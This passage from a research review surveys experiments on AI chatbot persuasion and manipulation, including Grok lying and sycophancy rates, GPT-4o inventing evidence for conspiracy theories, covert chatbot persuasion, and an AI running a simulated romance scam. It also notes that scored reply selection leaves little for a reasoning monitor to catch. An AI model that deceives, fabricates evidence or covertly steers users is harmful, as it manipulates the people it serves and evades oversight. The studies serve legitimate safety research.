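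Being able to reason evidently doesn't guarantee success, even in a game that xAI calls "particularly simple". A persuader that reasons could still lose by making its aim too obvious or failing to keep the conversation on course. xAI didn't report scores for Grok 4.1 without thinking, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps.

xAI did test both versions of Grok 4.1 on two related behaviours. One test gave the model a reason to lie, then asked it separately what it believed and checked whether the two answers agreed. The thinking version lied on 49% of questions and the other on 46%. The second test measured sycophancy, in this case how often a model gives a wrong answer because the user has suggested it. The thinking version did this 19% of the time and the other 23%.

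These differences are small and point in opposite directions, so they give little reason to think that reasoning makes Grok more or less manipulative overall. Neither test measured whether anyone changed their mind.

### Google's tests on people

Google DeepMind's tests are more informative about human listeners. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements. The researchers checked whether people strengthened or reversed their opinions, and whether they would then act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

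Among Gemini's replies about public policy, 30.3% contained at least one of the eight cues that the researchers counted when the prompt named manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% when it gave only a hidden goal. Yet people's opinions and actions on public policy didn't differ measurably between the two prompts. Naming tactics did increase one measure for investments, the share of people who strengthened their opinion, and one for supplements, the share who reversed it.

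Some tactics may even have put people off. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's opinions, while those in which it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini might have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

This experiment shows that giving the model a list of manipulative tactics often adds little to giving it a goal. It doesn't test the model's own planning, because the tactics came from the prompt. Gemini may have worked out a better approach itself, or it may have needed no particular approach to argue one side well. The results can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers didn't vary how much Gemini reasoned.

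Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller study with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wasn't measurably better at changing opinions or behaviour. Google also judged 99.98% of the samples it checked of Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to be comprehensible. It could therefore have looked for plans in the reasoning behind the persuasive conversations, but its manipulation results cover only what the model said and what people did.

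The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) is the closest Google has come to testing how a model's reasoning affects people. For the manipulation test, Google ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which makes the model reason for longer. The model's largest effect compared with written information was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups. If 20% of people who read information changed their minds, the odds would be 1 to 4. With an odds ratio of 3.6, the odds for people who talked to the chatbot would be 3.6 to 4, so about 47% of them would change their minds.

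Because the figures match, a newer model with a longer reasoning mode seems to have had no obvious advantage. But each figure is only the largest of several results, and the models differ in more than how long they reason. For hacking, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think and found that the extra reasoning didn't make it more capable. Google DeepMind reported no such comparison for manipulation. That comparison would only have measured the effect of additional reasoning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons even without Deep Think.

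### What else changes when the model changes

Comparisons between a reasoning model and one without reasoning are hard to interpret because developers also change so much else. A newer reasoning model may know more, follow instructions better or have learned a more likeable style. If it persuades more people, any of these could be the cause. If the model without reasoning is larger or has had more training in conversation, those advantages could hide a benefit of reasoning.

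Message length also complicates the comparison. A model that reasons first may find more to say, and Zhao and colleagues found that longer messages usually persuaded listener models more often. If people also respond to the amount of information, a reasoning model could do better just by supplying more of it. Requiring both models to write messages of the same length would remove this advantage, but it could also remove part of what reasoning contributes, since reasoning might help partly by finding relevant facts.

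Models also differ in what they refuse to do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A test that measured only success on these topics would make Gemini seem by far the most persuasive, even if the other two were more persuasive when they tried. Kowal and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring attempts separately.

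Switching thinking on can also change how often a model refuses. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with and without thinking on a set of harmful tasks that included fraud and harassment. It carried out 14% of the tasks with thinking and 4% without. If a persuasion test asked Grok to do something harmful, the thinking version might score higher because it agreed more often.

*Entertain, then Cancel*, a 2026 study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", warns that turning thinking on can also change the hidden instructions or formatting that a model receives. To avoid this, the study used prompts that were identical except for an empty space where the thinking would go. It also limited how long the models could think, keeping everything else the same, to see whether more thinking led to a larger effect.

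### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to talk to the same model with thinking either on or off and then measured how much they changed their minds. Existing studies either compare thinking on and off but use models as listeners, or use human listeners without varying thinking.

An experiment comparing a model with and without reasoning would have to hide the reasoning from participants, because people trust an AI more when they can see it reason. Both versions would also have to take equally long to reply, since speed may affect how people judge a chatbot. The experiment should include conversations in which the persuader needs to find out what the listener cares about.

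If the thinking version did better, researchers would still need to find out whether it had planned around the listener or only remembered better facts. They could test this by controlling what the model thinks about. *Entertain, then Cancel* did something similar by inserting a sentence about the speaker's intention into the model's thinking. For one group of listeners, the model's thinking could begin with a sentence about their likely objections, and for another group, with a sentence about the evidence. If the first group changed their minds more, even though the model thought for the same length of time and used the same number of facts with both groups, that would be good evidence that planning around the listener helps.

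## Large experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive

No one seems to have tested the same chatbot, with and without reasoning, on people. But three research programmes have varied other things about persuasive chatbots. They changed the models' instructions and training, stopped them from using facts, limited them to a single message and slowed them down to human speed. Some of these changes also gave a chatbot more or less opportunity to plan, so the results put rough limits on how much planning can have contributed to persuasion.

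### Eight ways to instruct a chatbot

In the largest programme, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hardly any of the models could have reasoned in writing before replying. Grok 3 had an optional reasoning mode, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Llama and Qwen models had no built-in reasoning. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o still shifted participants' views by 11.8 points. So a chatbot can be very persuasive without written reasoning, regardless of what its network computes internally.

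Each chatbot received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a strategy, and the last described all six and told the model to switch to whichever was most persuasive. The table compares each prompt with the basic one, in points of attitude change. The last two columns come from the third experiment, which used the newest models.

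| Prompt | Difference from basic, all experiments | Difference from basic, third experiment | Factual claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategy | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| What other people think | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
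| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Overall, chatbots moved people by 8.34 points with the basic prompt and 10.60 with the information prompt.

The deep canvassing prompt told the model to begin with open questions, reflect back what the person said, and offer evidence only once it understood their view. The persuader in the tram example does something similar when it asks people how they get to work. Deep canvassing was the least persuasive approach in this experiment. One reason may be that asking questions gains little when the same argument works fairly well on nearly everyone. Participants could also leave after two turns, so a chatbot that listened first sometimes had little time left to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may see an AI as less empathic than a human, in which case listening would help a chatbot less than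 it helps a human canvasser.

The free-choice prompt comes closest to asking for a plan. A persuader that could predict the effect of each strategy should do at least as well with six strategies as with one, because it can always pick the best. Chatbots given this prompt did about 0.9 points worse than those told only to supply information. They evidently didn't choose very well, so there is some room for a better planner to improve on them.

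### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference in persuasiveness between prompts to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They used GPT-4o to identify the claims in every message, and in a sample they checked, its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the conditions they tested.

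If that is the main mechanism, a persuader needs knowledge and speed more than strategy. But the number of claims can't be the only thing that matters. Chatbots prompted to emphasise what other people think made nearly three times as many claims as those given the basic prompt, but were slightly less persuasive in the third experiment. The correlation across prompts is also very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.77 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

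Accuracy fell when the models made more claims. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the information prompt and 78% with the others. The researchers also told one Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, but this didn't make it measurably more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. They conclude that false claims are more likely to be a by-product of persuasive prompts than the reason those prompts work.

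So a chatbot may deceive people without planning to, because it was prompted to give more facts than it can reliably supply. If one of its false claims changes someone's mind, the chatbot has manipulated them under the definition used here.

### Knowing the listener in advance

In about half of the conversations, the chatbot also received information about the person it was talking to. At first this was the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Later versions added details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and the researchers trained some models to use them. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

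Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit of personalisation as a sign that people don't differ very much in how they respond to political messages. Seeing the bot's preferences helped o3 far more in MindGames, probably because the wrong fact could lose the game, whereas a political fact that fails to persuade someone seldom turns them against the policy.

The 0.43 points measure only what a chatbot gains from having some personal information before the conversation, not the whole value of having a listener model. Chatbots without that information could still read and respond to everything the person wrote during the conversation. Most of these models also had no chance to reason about how to use the information, and a reasoning model might have done more with a paragraph explaining someone's views.

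### Choosing replies by their final effect

Another part of the programme looks much more like planning. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model scored them and sent the best. Whether this counts as looking ahead depends on what the score predicts.

The researchers cut each of 56,283 earlier conversations into partial ones, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They trained the scoring model to predict from each part how persuasive the whole conversation would be. The model can therefore favour a question that does not persuade by itself. The researchers also trained it to predict the person's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, mainly to stop it from learning accidental patterns.

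How far the scores can stand in for looking ahead depends on how well the persuaders in the training data used what they learned. Suppose the scoring model had learned from two-turn conversations about the tram line. After asking how someone travels, the earlier persuaders made the right argument in a fraction *q* of cases, gaining 10 points, and the wrong one in the rest, losing 10. The average result of asking was

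10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

Talking about fares twice gained 6, so the scoring model will score the question higher only if *q* is above 0.8. If the earlier persuaders often failed to use the answer well, the model will score the question lower even for a chatbot that would use the answer perfectly. A planner that worked out its own second move wouldn't make this mistake.

In the open models, scoring possible replies and choosing each one by its predicted effect added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. It lifted a small Llama model from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only an estimated 0.26 points, and the true effect could be zero.

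The scoring model tended to select replies with more facts, but this added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which seems too few to explain the whole gain. At 0.30 points per claim, they would add about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the improvement. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply here, but the scoring model probably also selected claims that were better or suited the listener better. Letting the system use personal information about the listener added another 0.9 points in these models, a small effect but about twice the average for personalisation.

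Among the large commercial models, scoring added only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

This system selects every reply for its expected effect on the listener's final opinion, and the only trace of that selection is a list of scores. This is a problem for anyone hoping to catch manipulation by reading a model's written reasoning.

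### Facts without persuasion, and persuasion without facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with AI make people less confident in conspiracy theories. Across two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. In the standard version, the AI received this description and argued against the theory over three rounds of chat. The other versions each changed one thing. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2. The table gives the average fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

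| Version | Experiment | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | First | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | First | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | First | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | First | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| AI forbidden to use evidence or reasoning | First | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | Second | 14.6 |
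| Single message | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | Second | 1.4 |

When GPT-4 couldn't use evidence or reasoning but was still instructed to persuade "very effectively", it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. These conversations had about a third of the standard effect.

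In the version that only informed people, the prompt set no goal of persuasion. It asked for accurate information about the evidence and a detailed response to any claims the person had made. Belief fell by about as much as in the standard version. A model can hardly plan to persuade someone without trying to, so this is good evidence that much of the effect requires no persuasive plan. GPT-4 may have inferred that the conversation was meant to reduce belief in the conspiracy theory, but its instructions didn't ask for that.

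The prompt for the version without facts also banned critical thinking and alternative explanations, the methods most useful to a planner arguing against a conspiracy theory. Because the prompt took away much of what the chatbot could plan with, the comparison can't show how little planning achieves when only the facts are missing.

The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. Costello and colleagues calculate that in the first experiment they could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. If a persuasive plan added two points to what the facts achieved, they would probably have missed it.

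The short replies complicate the case for claim density. They halved the number of words and reduced the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, yet people's beliefs fell by at least as much. At 0.30 points per claim, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The interval for the actual difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, so it just excludes a loss of that size. Each claim may not have the same effect on political issues as on conspiracy theories, but the result makes sense if GPT-4 dropped the least persuasive claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than a lot of it.

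### One message instead of a conversation

A persuader that sends only one message can't ask a question, wait for the answer and use it later. The extra persuasion from a conversation, compared with a single message, is therefore the most that planning across several turns could add.

Back-and-forth conversation seems to account for between a fifth and a third of the persuasive effect. In the second conspiracy experiment, a single message from GPT-5.2 kept an estimated 79% of the standard conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). On political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message moved people by 6.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 with GPT-4.5, about two-thirds of the effect of conversations with the same models.

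Planning can explain at most part of that remainder. A chatbot that replies several times can also present more facts and answer objections as they arise, and neither requires it to look ahead.

But a model can plan a single message too. GPT-5.2 might have considered several pieces of evidence against a theory and imagined how the person would answer each. It also started with an unusual advantage, because people had already explained in the survey what they believed and why. In an ordinary conversation, the chatbot would have to find this out itself, so knowing when to ask might matter much more.

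### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The same method also works in reverse, to promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The first three of their four experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of pro-conspiracy claims that a fact-checking model rated false.

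| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%.

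This is manipulation by a model with no built-in reasoning. A monitor that read only written reasoning would have had nothing to check, though one that read the replies could have found the false claims. The prompt supplied the goal and permission to lie, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have decided to deceive anyone by itself. But it shows that once a model has such a goal, it can invent suitable evidence without first reasoning in writing.

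Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, whereas on political issues telling a model to fabricate evidence had not made it more persuasive. These results are compatible because political questions usually have true facts on both sides, but fact-checking rated 91% of these conspiracy theories as false, so a model arguing for them soon runs out of accurate claims to make. Good safeguards can also prevent a model from trying. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

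### Debaters who had weeks to prepare

If planning matters a great deal, we might expect people who prepare thoroughly to keep up with a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI compete with several groups of people in typed conversations about British policies. The listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person. The researchers paid the best human persuaders bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about.

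| Human persuaders | Preparation | Attitude change, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

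All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. Forty-three came back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's attitude, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Canvassers never get this kind of feedback. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the one-point improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

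Even the highest estimate for an individual human persuader, 9.9 points, was four points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

The debaters beat the ordinary workers by more than three points, and preparation may have been part of the reason. But they also knew more about politics, had years of practice in argument and had picked their favourite subjects, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from planning.

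### The AI at human speed

The AI's most obvious advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI began replying in under a second and wrote 294. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had another version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

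The slower AI used the same models, with the same knowledge and whatever strategic ability they had. If they had been beating debaters mainly by strategy, some of their lead would probably have survived. None of it did, so the volume of information is the more likely explanation. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the fast one. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

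However, the debaters presumably planned, and the AI may have planned about equally well, so the tie doesn't show that neither side was planning. Fifty-five words also leave less room to carry out a strategy.

The experiment can't separate the effects of length and delay because the researchers changed both at once. A long wait might make a listener lose interest even if the message is just as good. The conspiracy experiment with short replies doesn't show which one mattered, since those replies still averaged nearly 200 words. Separating the two would require one version with short, immediate replies and another with long, delayed ones.

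It is also unclear how much the AI reasoned. The researchers used six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. All except ChatGPT-4o have built-in reasoning they can use before replying, but the paper's main text doesn't give their settings. A model would normally need several seconds to write 294 words, so the delay of less than a second probably measures the time until the reply started to appear. If so, most replies can have had only a sentence or two of written reasoning before them. The slower AI's 92-second wait may not have given it any more time to reason, because the system drew each delay at random to match human timing.

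Costello and colleagues also name the version of GPT-5.2 they used but don't give its reasoning setting in their description of the method. GPT-5.2's larger effect in the second experiment therefore isn't evidence that reasoning made it more persuasive, especially since the participants were different too.

### Donations, and what remained months later

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared how well AI and professional canvassers raise money. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. After a conversation about the charity, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

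The researchers had told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, because an earlier study had found this effective, so at least the main strategy came from them. Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from emotional appeals to helping people make a specific plan to give. The ratings may be uniformly higher only because people who had been persuaded thought well of the persuader, so they don't show which techniques worked.

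In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among those who answered the political questions, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

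The small remaining effect makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It provides little evidence about what planning could do over time, because the human persuaders were rewarded for changing attitudes by the end of the conversation and the AI had no instructions about making the change last.

### Is choosing the right fact a kind of planning?

Someone who thinks persuasion depends on planning could reply that a persuader still has to choose which facts to mention. A fact about hospital waiting times will not persuade a listener who is worried about tax. If chatbots persuade with relevant facts, they must be tracking what the listener thinks, and on this view that tracking is already a form of planning.

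Choosing a relevant fact does require a listener model, even if it's a crude one that represents only what the person has just said. But a language model can choose a relevant fact without considering alternatives or imagining how the listener will respond. If someone says that the flag on the moon was waving, GPT-4 can mention the rod that held it out, because people who discuss the moon landings have so often given that answer. This is associative theory of mind in Moore and colleagues' sense, and it falls short of deliberative planning.

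A persuader with enough facts may not have to choose carefully among them. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim may add a little, a large number of claims may make a case look strong, or making more claims may raise the chance of hitting on the one that matters to this listener. In the last case, a persuader who knew exactly what the listener needed to hear could manage with one claim, and a persuader who didn't could make up for it by making many. For example, if each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that changes someone's mind, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37.

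This works only if the other 36 claims do no harm. In MindGames they would have lost the game, and in the tram example the wrong argument hurt as much as the right one helped. But in a typed conversation with a stranger about public policy, an irrelevant fact may do nothing worse than take a few seconds to read.

The experiments do contain signs that selection matters. GPT-4's short replies contained a third fewer claims but weren't measurably less persuasive, and the scoring model increased Llama's persuasiveness by more than its few extra claims would predict. Coaching increased the debaters' factual claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, from about three to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Per claim, the debaters were more than twice as persuasive, possibly because they chose better facts, although they may also have explained them better or come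 across as human. They had weeks to prepare, so they may have chosen many of their facts before they met the listener.

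## Experiments on actions and on influence over weeks

Most experiments on persuasive chatbots have measured opinions at the end of one conversation with someone who had agreed to talk. There is little to plan in that situation. Planning should matter more when the persuader wants the listener to act, since people can agree with a cause for years without doing anything. It should also matter more when the listener is guarded and the persuader has to earn their trust before arguing, and when influence has to build up over several conversations.

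### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Most of them talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral, such as recycling.

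In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. People were also 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation rather than switch it to another charity, and they gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their own bonus.

This experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of prompt. Across these conditions, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on people's opinions and the effect on whether they signed the petition. How much people said they had learned from the conversation correlated at 0.87 with the effect on their support for the petition, and at −0.15 with the effect on signing.

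With only 15 conditions, the first of these correlations could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation would also be low if the conditions hardly differed in their effect on signing, because most of the remaining variation would be noise. A direct comparison of prompts is more convincing. Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other persuasive prompts, but they raised signing by similar amounts (12 and 13 points respectively). Claim density, which explains much of the effect on opinions, doesn't seem to explain why people act.

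A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. People who already agree don't need more facts, but they may need encouragement to sign.

The second experiment compared eight prompts, which together raised signing by 19.7 points. The three most effective and the least effective were:

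| What the prompt told the chatbot to do | Increase in signing, in points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a promise | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Results for the other four prompts fell between those in the last two rows. These prompts instructed the chatbot to arouse empathy or outrage, to describe the person as someone who acts on their values, to have them imagine regretting not acting, or to show what one person's action can achieve.

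Of these strategies, moving someone step by step towards a promise is the closest to a plan that covers several turns, and it beat giving facts by 4.4 points. But helping people decide when and where to act did about as well, and in that case the listener makes the plan. The prompts supplied both strategies, so the chatbots didn't have to devise them.

Free choice did best here, though in the earlier experiments on political opinions it did worse than giving facts. This is slight evidence for planning, since a chatbot that can judge which approach suits a listener should benefit from having several. But free choice beat the next best prompt by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance with about 1,000 people per prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people into the conversation may matter more than choosing the right technique.

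Written reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary for this kind of influence either. The second experiment used both GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before it replies. The results were broadly similar across models. But persuading someone to leave a job or change their diet might take more forethought than getting a signature, which takes only a minute to give.

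### When beliefs move during a conversation

A persuader that asks questions first and argues later should have little effect at the start of a conversation and more towards the end. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system for tracking when beliefs change. After every message from the persuader, it asks people how far they agree with a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid. GPT-5 was the persuader and usually had four turns.

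About half of the people barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly reverted. This is the opposite order from the tram example, where the persuader that looks ahead gains nothing on its first turn and everything on its second. GPT-5 seems to have had most of its effect with its opening arguments, which fits the earlier finding that a single message has most of the effect of a conversation.

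The two groups may be less distinct than they sound, because they came from a method that sorts people into clusters and contained only 44 and 40 people. Rating a claim after every message might also make people settle on a view sooner than they otherwise would. A persuader can also plan to open with its best argument. GPT-5 reasons by default, but Moore and colleagues analysed only its messages.

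They also tested how well language models imitate a listener, which matters for any persuader that plans by imagining the listener's replies. Another model rated how human the listener seemed in each conversation. Real people scored 80 out of 100, an ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65, and a simulated listener that explicitly tracked several connected beliefs scored 81. The simulations ran without reasoning, so a reasoning model might do better. Still, a persuader that relied on an ordinary model to predict someone's reaction might prepare for the wrong one.

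### Guarded listeners

People may be less guarded with a chatbot than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Everyone's partner was a language model, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

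A persuader that meets fewer objections has less need to anticipate them. But most people have little at stake in choosing when to exercise, and someone defending their religion or party might object to anything a persuader says.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, an Italian study in which 770 adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and the same topic, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The researchers encouraged participants to look for mistakes in what the chatbot wrote and offered them ready-made replies, such as asking whether it was sure.

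People's convictions changed little from week to week. Those who reported changing their views more tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy effortful thinking. The "only" in the paper's title is too strong, because people's traits and their engagement with the study together accounted for about a third of the variation in how much they said their views had changed, and no group skipped the conversations. Carrillo and colleagues varied neither the chatbot's memory nor its long-term goals, so the study tests the effect of repeated conversations, not what a chatbot could do with a month-long plan.

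### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Joshua Kalla and two colleagues ran a longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and let 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

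Under the covert instruction, the chatbot had to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar subjects, and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and it could not bring up basic income if there was no opening.

The chatbot had some information about its users. The service kept past conversations, and participants who already used another AI could have it write a summary of their preferences and history, which the researchers added to the chatbot's instructions. But the covert instruction applied to each conversation separately. It didn't include any direction to plan across conversations, such as by tracking the chatbot's arguments and the person's answers or working out what to try next. The default model, DeepSeek V3.2, ran with thinking switched off, and only 28% of participants ever switched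 to Claude Sonnet 5, which reasoned before replying. So for most participants, the chatbot had no written reasoning in which to plan.

The table compares the main effects, including one from a preliminary test on social media:

| Type of persuasion | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert remarks, everyone assigned to them | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for people the argument reached | 0.068 |
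| Covert argument while people discussed social media as a task | 0.17 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The covert treatment lasted eight weeks, but people received little of it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned. To reach even that level, the researchers had to add an economics news story and some suggested topics to the service after five weeks. On average, the chatbot argued its assigned side to each person in only 1.2 conversations, so there was almost no repeated exposure through which an effect could accumulate.

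The result was weak partly because the chatbot seldom made the argument, but more because its remarks were not very persuasive. The argument reached about half of the people who completed the final survey, so the overall effect was roughly 0.51 × 0.068, or 0.035. Reaching everyone would have doubled it. Reaching the same half with something as persuasive as the open conversation would have raised it to 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

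People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard roughly one more argument than those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. If an extra conversation had added as much as the average one, the difference would have been only about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference that small, so this result isn't strong evidence that repetition fails.

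In the social media test, the chatbot covertly argued that social media are good for mental health. These arguments had about five times the effect of the remarks about basic income, without any plan linking one session to another. Covert persuasion can evidently work when people are already discussing the subject. But the instruction was also less restrained. It listed arguments to use, called for steering web searches towards favourable sources, and didn't limit the chatbot to one mention per conversation.

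The effect on views about social media fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 by the end of the study. If other effects fade like this, one remark may wear off before the next. A persuader could make its remarks longer or more frequent, but even with brief remarks, people were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that planned over weeks might have chosen better times to make its case, but this experiment didn't allow such planning.

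### A week with a plan

An experiment on romance scams did give the persuader a week-long plan. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), participants texted two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was an AI and the other was a trained university employee. Both followed an agenda for gaining trust that the researchers had based on real scams. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

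Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the app for the AI and four (18%) did so for the human. They also reported trusting the AI more than the human.

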